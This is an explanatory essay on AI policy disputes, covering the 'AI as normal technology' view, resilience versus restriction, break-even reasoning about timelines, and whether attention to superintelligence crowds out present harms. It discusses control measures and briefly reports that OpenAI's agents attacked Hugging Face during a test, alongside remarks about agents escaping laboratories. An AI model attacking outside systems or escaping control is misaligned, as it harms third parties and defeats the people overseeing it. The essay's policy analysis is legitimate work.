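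This part of the argument is persuasive about jobs and economic growth, and it fits the finding that AI has increased the amount of code written much more than the number of software releases. The argument is weaker if AI can also do the later stages. In the example above, AI that also built the product and redesigned the workplace might cut 20 years to five. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that much of what an organisation knows is not written down, and that learning by trial and error in the real world is expensive and sometimes deadly. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, while AlphaZero learned chess in hours, because cars cannot safely make as many mistakes while learning.

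#### Who stays in control?

Narayanan and Kapoor think that superintelligence, as usually described, is an incoherent idea. They think the focus should be on power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. People have always gained power by using tools, so Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI should be compared with people who use AI. AI far outperforms such people at chess, but they expect this to be true of few real-world tasks.

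They made two testable predictions: AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams of them, at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think experiments in which an AI persuades someone to give a small sum to charity do not settle the second prediction, because people often give to charity willingly.

If they are right, controlling AI is mostly a matter of engineering and management. They place little weight on training a model to have good values, or on having a person approve every action, which soon becomes a formality. Many ordinary methods lie between these extremes. A company can audit a system before using it, watch for unusual behaviour, and give it only the access it needs for its task. It can also make important actions reversible and install circuit breakers, which stop a system automatically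 when it crosses a safety limit. Stock exchanges introduced new circuit breakers after the crash of May 2010.

They think companies will mostly want such controls, because unreliable AI is bad for business. They think regulation should fill the gaps. Waymo had the best safety record among the self-driving companies they compare and also came out ahead commercially, while its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence and closed. They accept that social media went differently. When a car hits somebody, people know whom to blame, but it is much harder to show that a recommendation program harmed a teenager.

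The year's events somewhat weaken this view. The mathematician who worked on the Riemann hypothesis had AI to help him, but he says Claude far outpaced him near the end. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's risks come mainly from its deployment, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any customer had adopted them. A defender of the essay could fairly reply that OpenAI had neglected exactly the controls it recommends. But that is a reason to improve controls inside laboratories now rather than wait until the technology has spread.

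#### Why resilience instead of restriction?

Slow adoption of AI does not protect anyone from criminals, as Narayanan and Kapoor say in their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. An attacker can do harm without first redesigning a factory or persuading a hospital board. Narayanan and Kapoor propose countering misuse with resilience, a system's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it.

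They contrast resilience with nonproliferation, which tries to keep dangerous models out of the wrong hands. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no way to determine whether it will be used for marketing or fraud. Restricting who may have a model relies on a single barrier, and they estimate that models anyone can download are only months behind the best closed ones. Effective nonproliferation would therefore require increasingly harsh measures, such as licences to publish models. If somebody then found a much cheaper way to train dangerous models, the barrier would fail suddenly and society would have few other defences.

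Resilience means building defences outside the AI system itself. After the first internet worms caused billions of dollars of damage, companies improved browsers and operating systems and paid people to report flaws. Programs that find software flaws faster than any human have been freely available for years, and defenders have benefited from them too. For biological weapons, governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, which helps whether or not the attacker uses AI.

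This approach works best for harms that a society can survive and learn from, so it does little to reassure anyone who fears an irreversible loss of control. It would also be slow to build, because schools, hospitals and power companies would all have to improve their defences, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the US government is bad at organising such work. Their programme therefore gives governments a reason to start at once, even though people often cite the essay as a reason to relax.

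#### What have they said since?

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explained that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable, and that it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*. *At a glance* lists their later essays, which apply the idea to software engineers, lawyers and scientists. One argues that AGI is not a milestone, because no threshold of capability leads to sudden effects. In a 2026 interview with Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan allowed that AI might transform cognitive work as the industrial revolutions transformed physical work, but still over decades. In World Bank slides titled *AI as Normal Technology*, he advises policymakers to improve resilience and promote diffusion.

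The 2026 essay also lists three signs that an intervention is "extraordinary" and needs a stronger justification: the intervention restricts people because of harm that has not yet happened, it restricts people who would not be directly responsible for the harm, or it bypasses normal lawmaking. Amodei's proposed waiting period on self-improvement would restrict developers before any harm had happened, but it would not bypass normal lawmaking, since Congress would have to pass it. The developers it restricted would arguably also be directly responsible for the harm if they lost control of their own systems. By this test, the waiting period is less extraordinary than an emergency order stopping a company from selling a model that criminals might misuse.

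The AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects six of the original essay's claims, including that advanced AI will diffuse slowly, that control without alignment is enough, and that people need not prepare for risks that aren't immediate enough. The dispute about diffusion is partly about which examples to use. A hospital board decides whether to buy a sepsis tool, but a doctor can ask a chatbot for advice without consulting anyone, so the hospital's slowness is a poor guide to what the doctor will do.

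### Right about direction, wrong about speed?

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), the philosopher Dan Williams helps clarify what the two camps disagree about. He attributes three beliefs to the people in his title: AI will soon automate most AI research, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world very shortly afterwards. Each belief combines a claim about the direction of change with a claim about its speed and scale.

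Williams calls himself a responsible sceptic. He accepts that AI is improving rapidly and that nothing in principle stops machines from doing what people do. But the predicted change would be the largest and fastest in history, and such predictions usually fail. He thinks the best sceptical arguments show at most that progress will be slower and more uneven, and AI less powerful, than enthusiasts expect. None of these arguments is conclusive or shows that AI is developing in a different direction.

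Someone can start with strong doubts that AI could equal or surpass human intelligence and still take the possibility seriously. Suppose they gave it a 1 per cent chance a few years ago, and consider the results since then ten times as likely if it is true as if it is false. Their odds rise from 1:99 to 10:99, a probability of about 9 per cent. They should still think it unlikely, but should not ignore a chance that large of something so important.

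Agreeing that AI will one day surpass people does not by itself settle what governments should do now. Ng could have agreed, just as he imagined that people would one day crowd Mars, and still have thought it pointless to act. The prospect matters for policy now only if there is a reasonable chance that AI will surpass people before governments could get ready for it.

### When does the date matter?

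That condition can be made exact. Suppose that preparing now costs C. If superhuman AI arrives while a government is unprepared, this adds a loss L, and preparation would remove a share s of that loss. Let p be the chance that AI arrives before the government could finish preparing if it put off starting. Preparing now is worthwhile if

p · s · L > C,

or, equivalently, if p is greater than C/(s · L). This second expression gives the break-even probability.

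The figures in the table are invented, with L set at $1,000 billion. The cheap measure combines incident reporting with inspectors who can test models, and the expensive one is a moratorium on training more capable models.

| | Cheap measure | Moratorium |
|---|---|---|
| Cost, C | $1 billion | $200 billion |
| Share of the loss removed, s | 10% | 60% |
| Expected benefit if p = 5% | $5 billion | $30 billion |
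| Expected benefit if p = 50% | $50 billion | $300 billion |
| Break-even p | 1% | about 33% |

The cheap measure is worthwhile at both probabilities, so a sceptic who says 5 per cent and an enthusiast who says 50 per cent should both support it, even though they disagree about timelines. The moratorium would lose $170 billion on average at 5 per cent and gain $100 billion at 50 per cent, so whether to support it depends on the forecast. In general, the date matters when reasonable people's probabilities fall on both sides of the break-even point.

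The value of p depends on the measure as well as on the technology. If AI has a 5 per cent chance of arriving in any given year, the chance that it arrives within one year is 5 per cent, but within ten years it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. A government should therefore be readier to start early on a measure that takes ten years to build than on one that takes a year. A legislature could vote for a moratorium within weeks, but the government would need inspectors to enforce it who know where the large data centres are and can tell what they are being used for. Training those inspectors and negotiating their access abroad takes years. Paying for them now would make a later moratorium possible without committing anyone to it.

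### Can this reasoning justify anything?

The formula is easy to abuse, because a large enough loss outweighs any cost, even if the loss is very unlikely. If human extinction counts as a loss of $1 quadrillion, the moratorium breaks even at a probability of about one in 3,000. Nobody can distinguish a risk of one in 3,000 from a risk of one in 300,000 when the event has never happened. The same reasoning would justify a moratorium on almost any research that somebody could connect with a catastrophe.

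Part of the answer is that drastic measures can cause catastrophes too. A moratorium in one country might let a less careful developer elsewhere get there first. If the measure adds q to the chance of an equally large loss, the condition becomes

(p · s − q) · L > C.

Making L larger strengthens the case for a measure only if p · s, the risk it removes, is greater than q, the risk it adds. At p = 5 per cent, the moratorium removes 3 percentage points of risk, so if it adds 4, it does harm however large the stakes are. The requirement to report incidents removes only half a percentage point, but it is hard to see how it could add even that much. Anyone who appeals to enormous stakes therefore has to show that the proposed measure reduces the danger overall.

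Narayanan and Kapoor object to putting any numbers on such risks. According to Austin ML Journal Club's summary, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that probabilities of AI risk lack a meaningful foundation such as the records insurers use. An insurer can price fire cover because many houses burn every year, but there is no such record for superintelligence. This is a good reason to distrust anyone who confidently puts the risk at 12 per cent. But a government that does nothing is also making a bet, even if it never states a number. With a break-even point, officials need only judge whether the chance is clearly above or below it. They can probably do this for the cheap measure but may not be able to for the moratorium, and the break-even point itself depends on guesses about the loss and the share of the risk removed.

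False alarms do harm that the table leaves out. In 1976 the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and stopped after doctors linked the vaccine to a rare paralysing illness. In February 2019 OpenAI held back its full GPT-2 language model for fear of misuse, then released it nine months later after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Caution may have been reasonable both times, but people who remember several such warnings are less likely to cooperate with the next one. If lost trust halved the share of the loss that a moratorium could remove, from 60 to 30 per cent, the moratorium's break-even probability would double to about 67 per cent.

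### What compromises are on offer?

One proposal is to base controls on measurements instead of forecasts. Xavier recommends "if-then" triggers, set in advance, that automatically start stricter controls, such as tighter access, independent review or suspension, if a certain ability or pattern of incidents appears. Several of the companies' safety rules and the recent proposals for capability thresholds work in a similar way. Sceptics can accept a trigger because it imposes little burden if the ability never appears, and people who expect the ability next year can accept it because it doesn't require agreement on dates first.

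A trigger works only if it leaves enough time to respond. Suppose a safeguard takes six months to put in place, while the ability it guards against doubles every four months. The ability will grow by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, in those six months, so the trigger has to be set at roughly a third of the dangerous level. Testers must also be able to detect the ability before it becomes dangerous. The World Economic Forum's *Global Future Council on Artificial General Intelligence* suggested in July 2026 that advances at the frontier might show up in cybersecurity before benchmarks, which would make cybersecurity a sensible place to look.

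Another compromise is to start with measures that are useful on every timeline. Xavier wants rules that still work if progress slows, continues at its current rate or speeds up sharply, since the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development found that current evidence could not rule out any of these. The Federation of American Scientists (2026), reporting on panels about the global risks of AGI, found strong agreement on "no-regrets" actions that improve preparedness and institutions' capacity and don't depend on a confident forecast. A small example is RAND's recommendation that the president of the European Commission order an official report on Europe's readiness for AGI.

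In May 2026 the World Economic Forum council published a briefing paper on this dispute, *Timelines and Policy Preparedness*. It argues that uncertainty about when AGI will come is delaying action, and that policymakers should prepare for AGI rather than try to predict its arrival. It recommends scenario planning, no-regrets actions and evidence-based governance. The council is not neutral, since Bengio, one of its two chairs, has signed the call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. But the paper's advice is mild enough for most sceptics to accept, and much of it overlaps with what Narayanan and Kapoor want.

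LawAI takes a similar approach called optionality, which means keeping as many good choices open as possible. It assumes that there is a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years, that the technology's abilities and risks are deeply uncertain, and that some government oversight will eventually be needed. *Radical Optionality* makes the same case and adds an assumption about building the institutions to provide that oversight. Hardly anyone has good enough evidence to reject the first assumption on the grounds that transformative AI is certainly 50 years away.

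"No regrets" measures do have some drawbacks. Inspectors cost money, reporting rules take up engineers' time, and an agency set up for a danger that never comes may look for other things to regulate. Legislators can limit these drawbacks by making the rules expire unless they vote to renew them. The harder problem is that these measures remove only part of the loss, 10 per cent in the example. If AI that can take over AI research arrives in 2027, a government that has only introduced reporting and inspection will know a great deal about what is happening but will still have to decide very quickly whether to stop it.

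## Does the attention come at the expense of present harms?

Even cheap preparations for superhuman AI take money and attention that governments could spend on harms AI already causes. The Dutch tax authority, for example, looked for fraud using risk-profiling software that was nowhere near human-level intelligence. The authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of families, demanded large repayments and pushed them into poverty, as volunteers who helped write the 2023 extinction statement recall in Time.

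Critics of talk about superintelligence make three charges. The first, displacement, is that a hypothetical danger takes attention, money and legislative time away from discrimination, surveillance and lost work. The second, distortion, is that the idea of AGI leads governments to make bad rules or decisions. The third, interest, is that the talk benefits the companies building the technology. Any of these could be true without the others. A company might profit from fear that takes no attention away from other problems, and an expert with nothing to gain might persuade a legislature to pass a bad law.

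### Does the future crowd out the present?

Alex Hanna and Emily Bender made an early version of the charge that concern about extinction displaces attention to present harms in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They listed wrongful arrests, spreading surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography as the real threats from AI. An essay in Undark explained how this displacement might work. People could in theory attend to both kinds of danger, but money and attention are finite, and the extinction statement itself called for making extinction risk a "priority".

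Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) takes a milder view, accepting that superintelligence could be extremely dangerous but arguing that policymakers should spend most of their time on more urgent risks. This ranking relied partly on a forecast, since in July 2025 Brookings saw "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research as well as an ordinary human technician. That assumption is no longer safe, given what METR found inside Anthropic. The point about limited resources doesn't depend on the forecast, but it needs evidence that attention to one concern reduces attention to the other.

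Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this on public opinion. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Three groups each read five news headlines with their opening lines, either about AI as a threat to humanity's survival, about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

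Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the harm was within ten years and how much it would matter. The headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such a disaster by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently lower concern about present harms. Every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely.

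One result did point towards displacement. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and with that many tests, about three would be false positives at the usual 5 per cent level even if no effect existed. After they adjusted for this, the result narrowly missed the threshold, with a p-value of 0.051. The third and largest experiment found a small change in the opposite direction, which could easily have been due to chance.

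*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, concludes that the charge of distraction "simply is not true". Hoes, more cautiously, told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present problems. The experiments measured people's reactions to a few headlines, not the effects of years of news coverage. Participants could also give every danger the highest rating, while a committee with time for only one bill has to choose which danger to address.

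### What happened to the laws and the money?

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 came five months after the extinction statement, when public interest in AI risk was high. It covered discrimination, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as the most powerful models. O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, objects that its strongest requirements applied to developers of large models, and that Britain went further by building a taskforce around extreme risks. He is right that the order was uneven, but Trump's decision to revoke it in January 2025 set back work on both present harms and extreme risks. In Europe, legislators kept the AI Act's rules on hiring and other sensitive uses when they added duties for general-purpose models.

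International meetings give the charge more support. At Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four discussions of risk dealt with subjects close to existential danger. The organisers said that other international and national processes were better suited to addressing bias and misinformation. This division of labour is reasonable only if those processes do address them.

The Paris summit of February 2025 is a rough test, because governments there had moved away from existential risk, as Brookings notes with approval. If that subject had been crowding out present harms, governments should then have given those harms more attention. But Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and the United States and Britain declined to sign a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. This suggests that interest in economic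 growth, more than concern about existential risk, was drawing governments' attention away from present harms. A single summit cannot prove that, especially one held three weeks after a new American president took office.

The available figures on charitable funding don't show that concern about extinction has drawn money away from present harms either. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. That November, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects. But ChatGPT had increased interest in every AI subject, and these groups might have received even more without the concern about extinction.

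Attention to superintelligence most plausibly displaces work on present harms through people's careers, because a doctoral student usually writes one thesis, while a foundation can increase its budget and a parliament can pass two bills. O’Sullivan argues that money and prestige draw young researchers towards superintelligence. He tracks much of the funding to donors in the effective altruism movement, which tries to do as much good as possible by careful calculation. Nobody seems to have measured how many of these researchers would otherwise have studied hiring software or police surveillance, and some might have studied neither.

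### Does the idea of AGI produce bad policy?

Mueller (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, calls AGI an illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance. He thinks people are wrong to believe that machine intelligence can be fully general, that machines will develop motives of their own, and that superior intelligence would give them unlimited power over the physical world and human institutions. Even if he is mistaken about all three, the idea of AGI could still have damaged policy.

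To check whether the idea of AGI has distorted a law, one can ask how the law would differ if nobody had ever thought of AGI. California's SB 53 and the EU's duties for the most capable models would change little. The bill from Sanders and Casar would lose its main subject, but it has not passed, so there is little sign so far that the idea has distorted binding law.

The charge is stronger for spending and for laws that governments never pass. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argues that the supposed race to AGI gives governments "an excuse to sit on their hands" while existing systems affect their citizens. Its example is Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who played down data centres' harm to the climate by arguing that people are not organised to solve climate change and that AGI has the best chance of doing so. The institute also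 describes a feeling in Washington that government must be taken apart and rebuilt for the age of AGI. By the same logic, it says, science may not need public funding if AGI will soon make the discoveries.

In these examples, the distortion comes from hope about AI rather than fear of it. A government that cuts a research programme because it expects machines to do the work soon may not be able to bring the scientists back if the machines arrive late. Someone who fears superintelligence has as much reason to object to this as the AI Now Institute does.

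The institute also blames warnings of existential risk for feeding an arms race with China and increasingly aggressive export controls. This is harder to establish, because the United States introduced its broad controls on advanced chips in October 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and justified them mainly by China's military use of the technology. Fear of AGI may have helped to tighten the controls later.

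Attention to AGI can also narrow the choices people discuss. The AI Now Institute complains that the debate over whether to speed up or slow down leaves out questions such as whether nurses should have a say in how hospitals use AI. Salvaggio reports that 77 per cent of the AI researchers in the March 2025 survey preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly. AlgorithmWatch, which works mainly on present harms, takes long-term risks seriously but thinks that disproportionate attention to superintelligence weakens the governance of highly capable models already in use.

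### Whom does the talk serve?

The AI Now Institute says that AGI has a "market-boosting function". If AGI always seems close, investors have a reason to keep paying for chips and data centres even when current products disappoint. O'Sullivan adds that warnings of catastrophe make company leaders look like humanity's reluctant and irreplaceable guardians. His best evidence comes from OpenAI in November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman over concerns about his candour. Microsoft offered to hire him and anyone who followed, and much of the staff threatened to leave. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. The episode shows how weak a company's safety arrangements can be when investors and employees oppose them.

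According to DAIR's web page for *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a paper by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, the pursuit of AGI has its roots in twentieth-century eugenics, and its supporters use the language of "safety" to evade accountability. TESCREAL is their acronym for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism and effective altruism. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, questions whether the label tells us anything. Even an accurate history would not settle whether AI is dangerous. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson were committed eugenicists, but the statistics of correlation they developed are still valid. The history could still be a good reason to ask whose welfare AI developers have in mind.

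In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) disputes the claim that companies invented the danger to advertise their products, distract from present harms or get rid of competitors. He points out that the researchers surveyed by AI Impacts, mostly academics without company ties, share the concern, and that 72 per cent of them wanted safety research to have higher priority. He also lists people who gave up money to speak out, such as Daniel Kokotajlo, who risked about $2 million in shares when he left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it. Yann LeCun, by contrast, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried, so people with a financial interest in AI can evidently hold either opinion.

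Alexander also shows that some founders had these fears before they had companies. Amodei took part in a long written discussion of superintelligence in October 2013, when he did not work in the technology industry. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said publicly that he hoped rival developers could cooperate on safety. Page Hedley, an adviser he hired that year, proposed a coalition of laboratories to avoid an arms race. Hedley recalls that Greg Brockman kept returning to how to raise more money and win.

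This is convincing evidence against O'Sullivan's claim that the distraction is deliberate. But it doesn't refute the AI Now Institute's point about investment, because a sincere belief can also serve an interest. Suppose 1,000 people could start an AI company and 50 of them sincerely expect superintelligence within ten years. Those 50 will probably work harder, ask for more money and give investors a more exciting reason to provide it. They could end up running most of the leading companies without anyone having lied.

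Interests may also affect which remedy a sincere person prefers. In May 2023, days before he signed the extinction statement, Altman warned that OpenAI might leave Europe if the AI Act proved too strict, though he soon withdrew the threat. He could have believed both that AI might kill everyone and that this law was a mistake. Asking whom a proposal would burden is more useful to a legislator than asking whether its author is sincere. A rule deserves less suspicion if it would burden its sponsor more than the sponsor's rivals.

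Samrat X and Sharma (2026) make the related point in *The men building AI want us to fear it* that company heads may be trying to fool us and AI may still kill us. If companies would issue the same warnings whether or not the danger was real, the warnings are not evidence either way. An official could ignore them and still assess the danger from test results, security incidents and the views of people with no commercial interest in AI.

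### Can the same rules serve both?

Several researchers had tried to join the two agendas before ChatGPT made the dispute widely known. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that the two groups of researchers needed each other, since work on present systems can set precedents for later and more powerful ones. Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone argued in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020) that the labels mix up four different things: how advanced the AI is, how soon its effects come, how certain they are and how extreme they are. For example, a government that used today's face recognition to make itself impossible to remove would do extreme and lasting harm, which would be hard to call either a near-term or a long-term problem.

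In *Bridging the gap* (2021), Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same rule for different reasons. The term comes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. O'Sullivan, for example, regards the talk of superintelligence as a strategy for power, but he suggests that governments could require developers to prove their systems safe before deployment, and that international agreements could limit the most dangerous research. Many people who fear extinction want the same measures.

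Some critics think work on present harms would also reduce the larger danger. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues that a rogue AI would have to get past several natural checkpoints, where researchers could stop it by solving tangible problems. This is plausible for systems that spread gradually through society, but the checkpoints would offer less protection against a system that escapes from a laboratory during testing.

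Incident reporting, outside audits and legal liability can help with both kinds of harm, but only if legislators design them for both. California's reporting duty covers serious incidents at frontier developers, so it would not have required the Dutch tax authority to report its wrongful accusations. A broader system could collect reports of wrongful accusations as well as escaped agents, and investigators might notice that the same weakness contributed to both, such as staff trusting a program they could not question. Auditors of hiring software and of frontier models need different skills, but they all need access to the system and protection from clients who dislike their findings.

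Liability works better for present harms than for catastrophes. Suppose a company with $10 billion in assets takes a one-in-1,000 risk of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the company can't pay more than it owns, so it expects to pay at most $10 million. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives it about a hundredth of the incentive it should have. By contrast, a family wrongly accused of fraud could recover its full loss, as long as the law gave it someone to sue and access to the evidence.

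On other measures, the two agendas compete. Publishing a model's parameters lets outsiders check it for bias and makes them less dependent on a few companies, but nobody can withdraw a published model if it turns out to help terrorists. Catching customers who misuse a model requires companies to monitor private conversations, which people worried about surveillance have good reason to oppose. A regulator with 50 technical staff has to divide them between inspecting frontier laboratories and examining benefit systems.

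The sharpest conflict may come in Congress, if a federal bill offers stricter safety rules for frontier models in return for overriding state AI laws. Someone who thinks extinction is a serious possibility might accept that trade, but a woman who has just lost a job because of a biased hiring program would probably reject it if the bill overrode the state law that would have let her sue.
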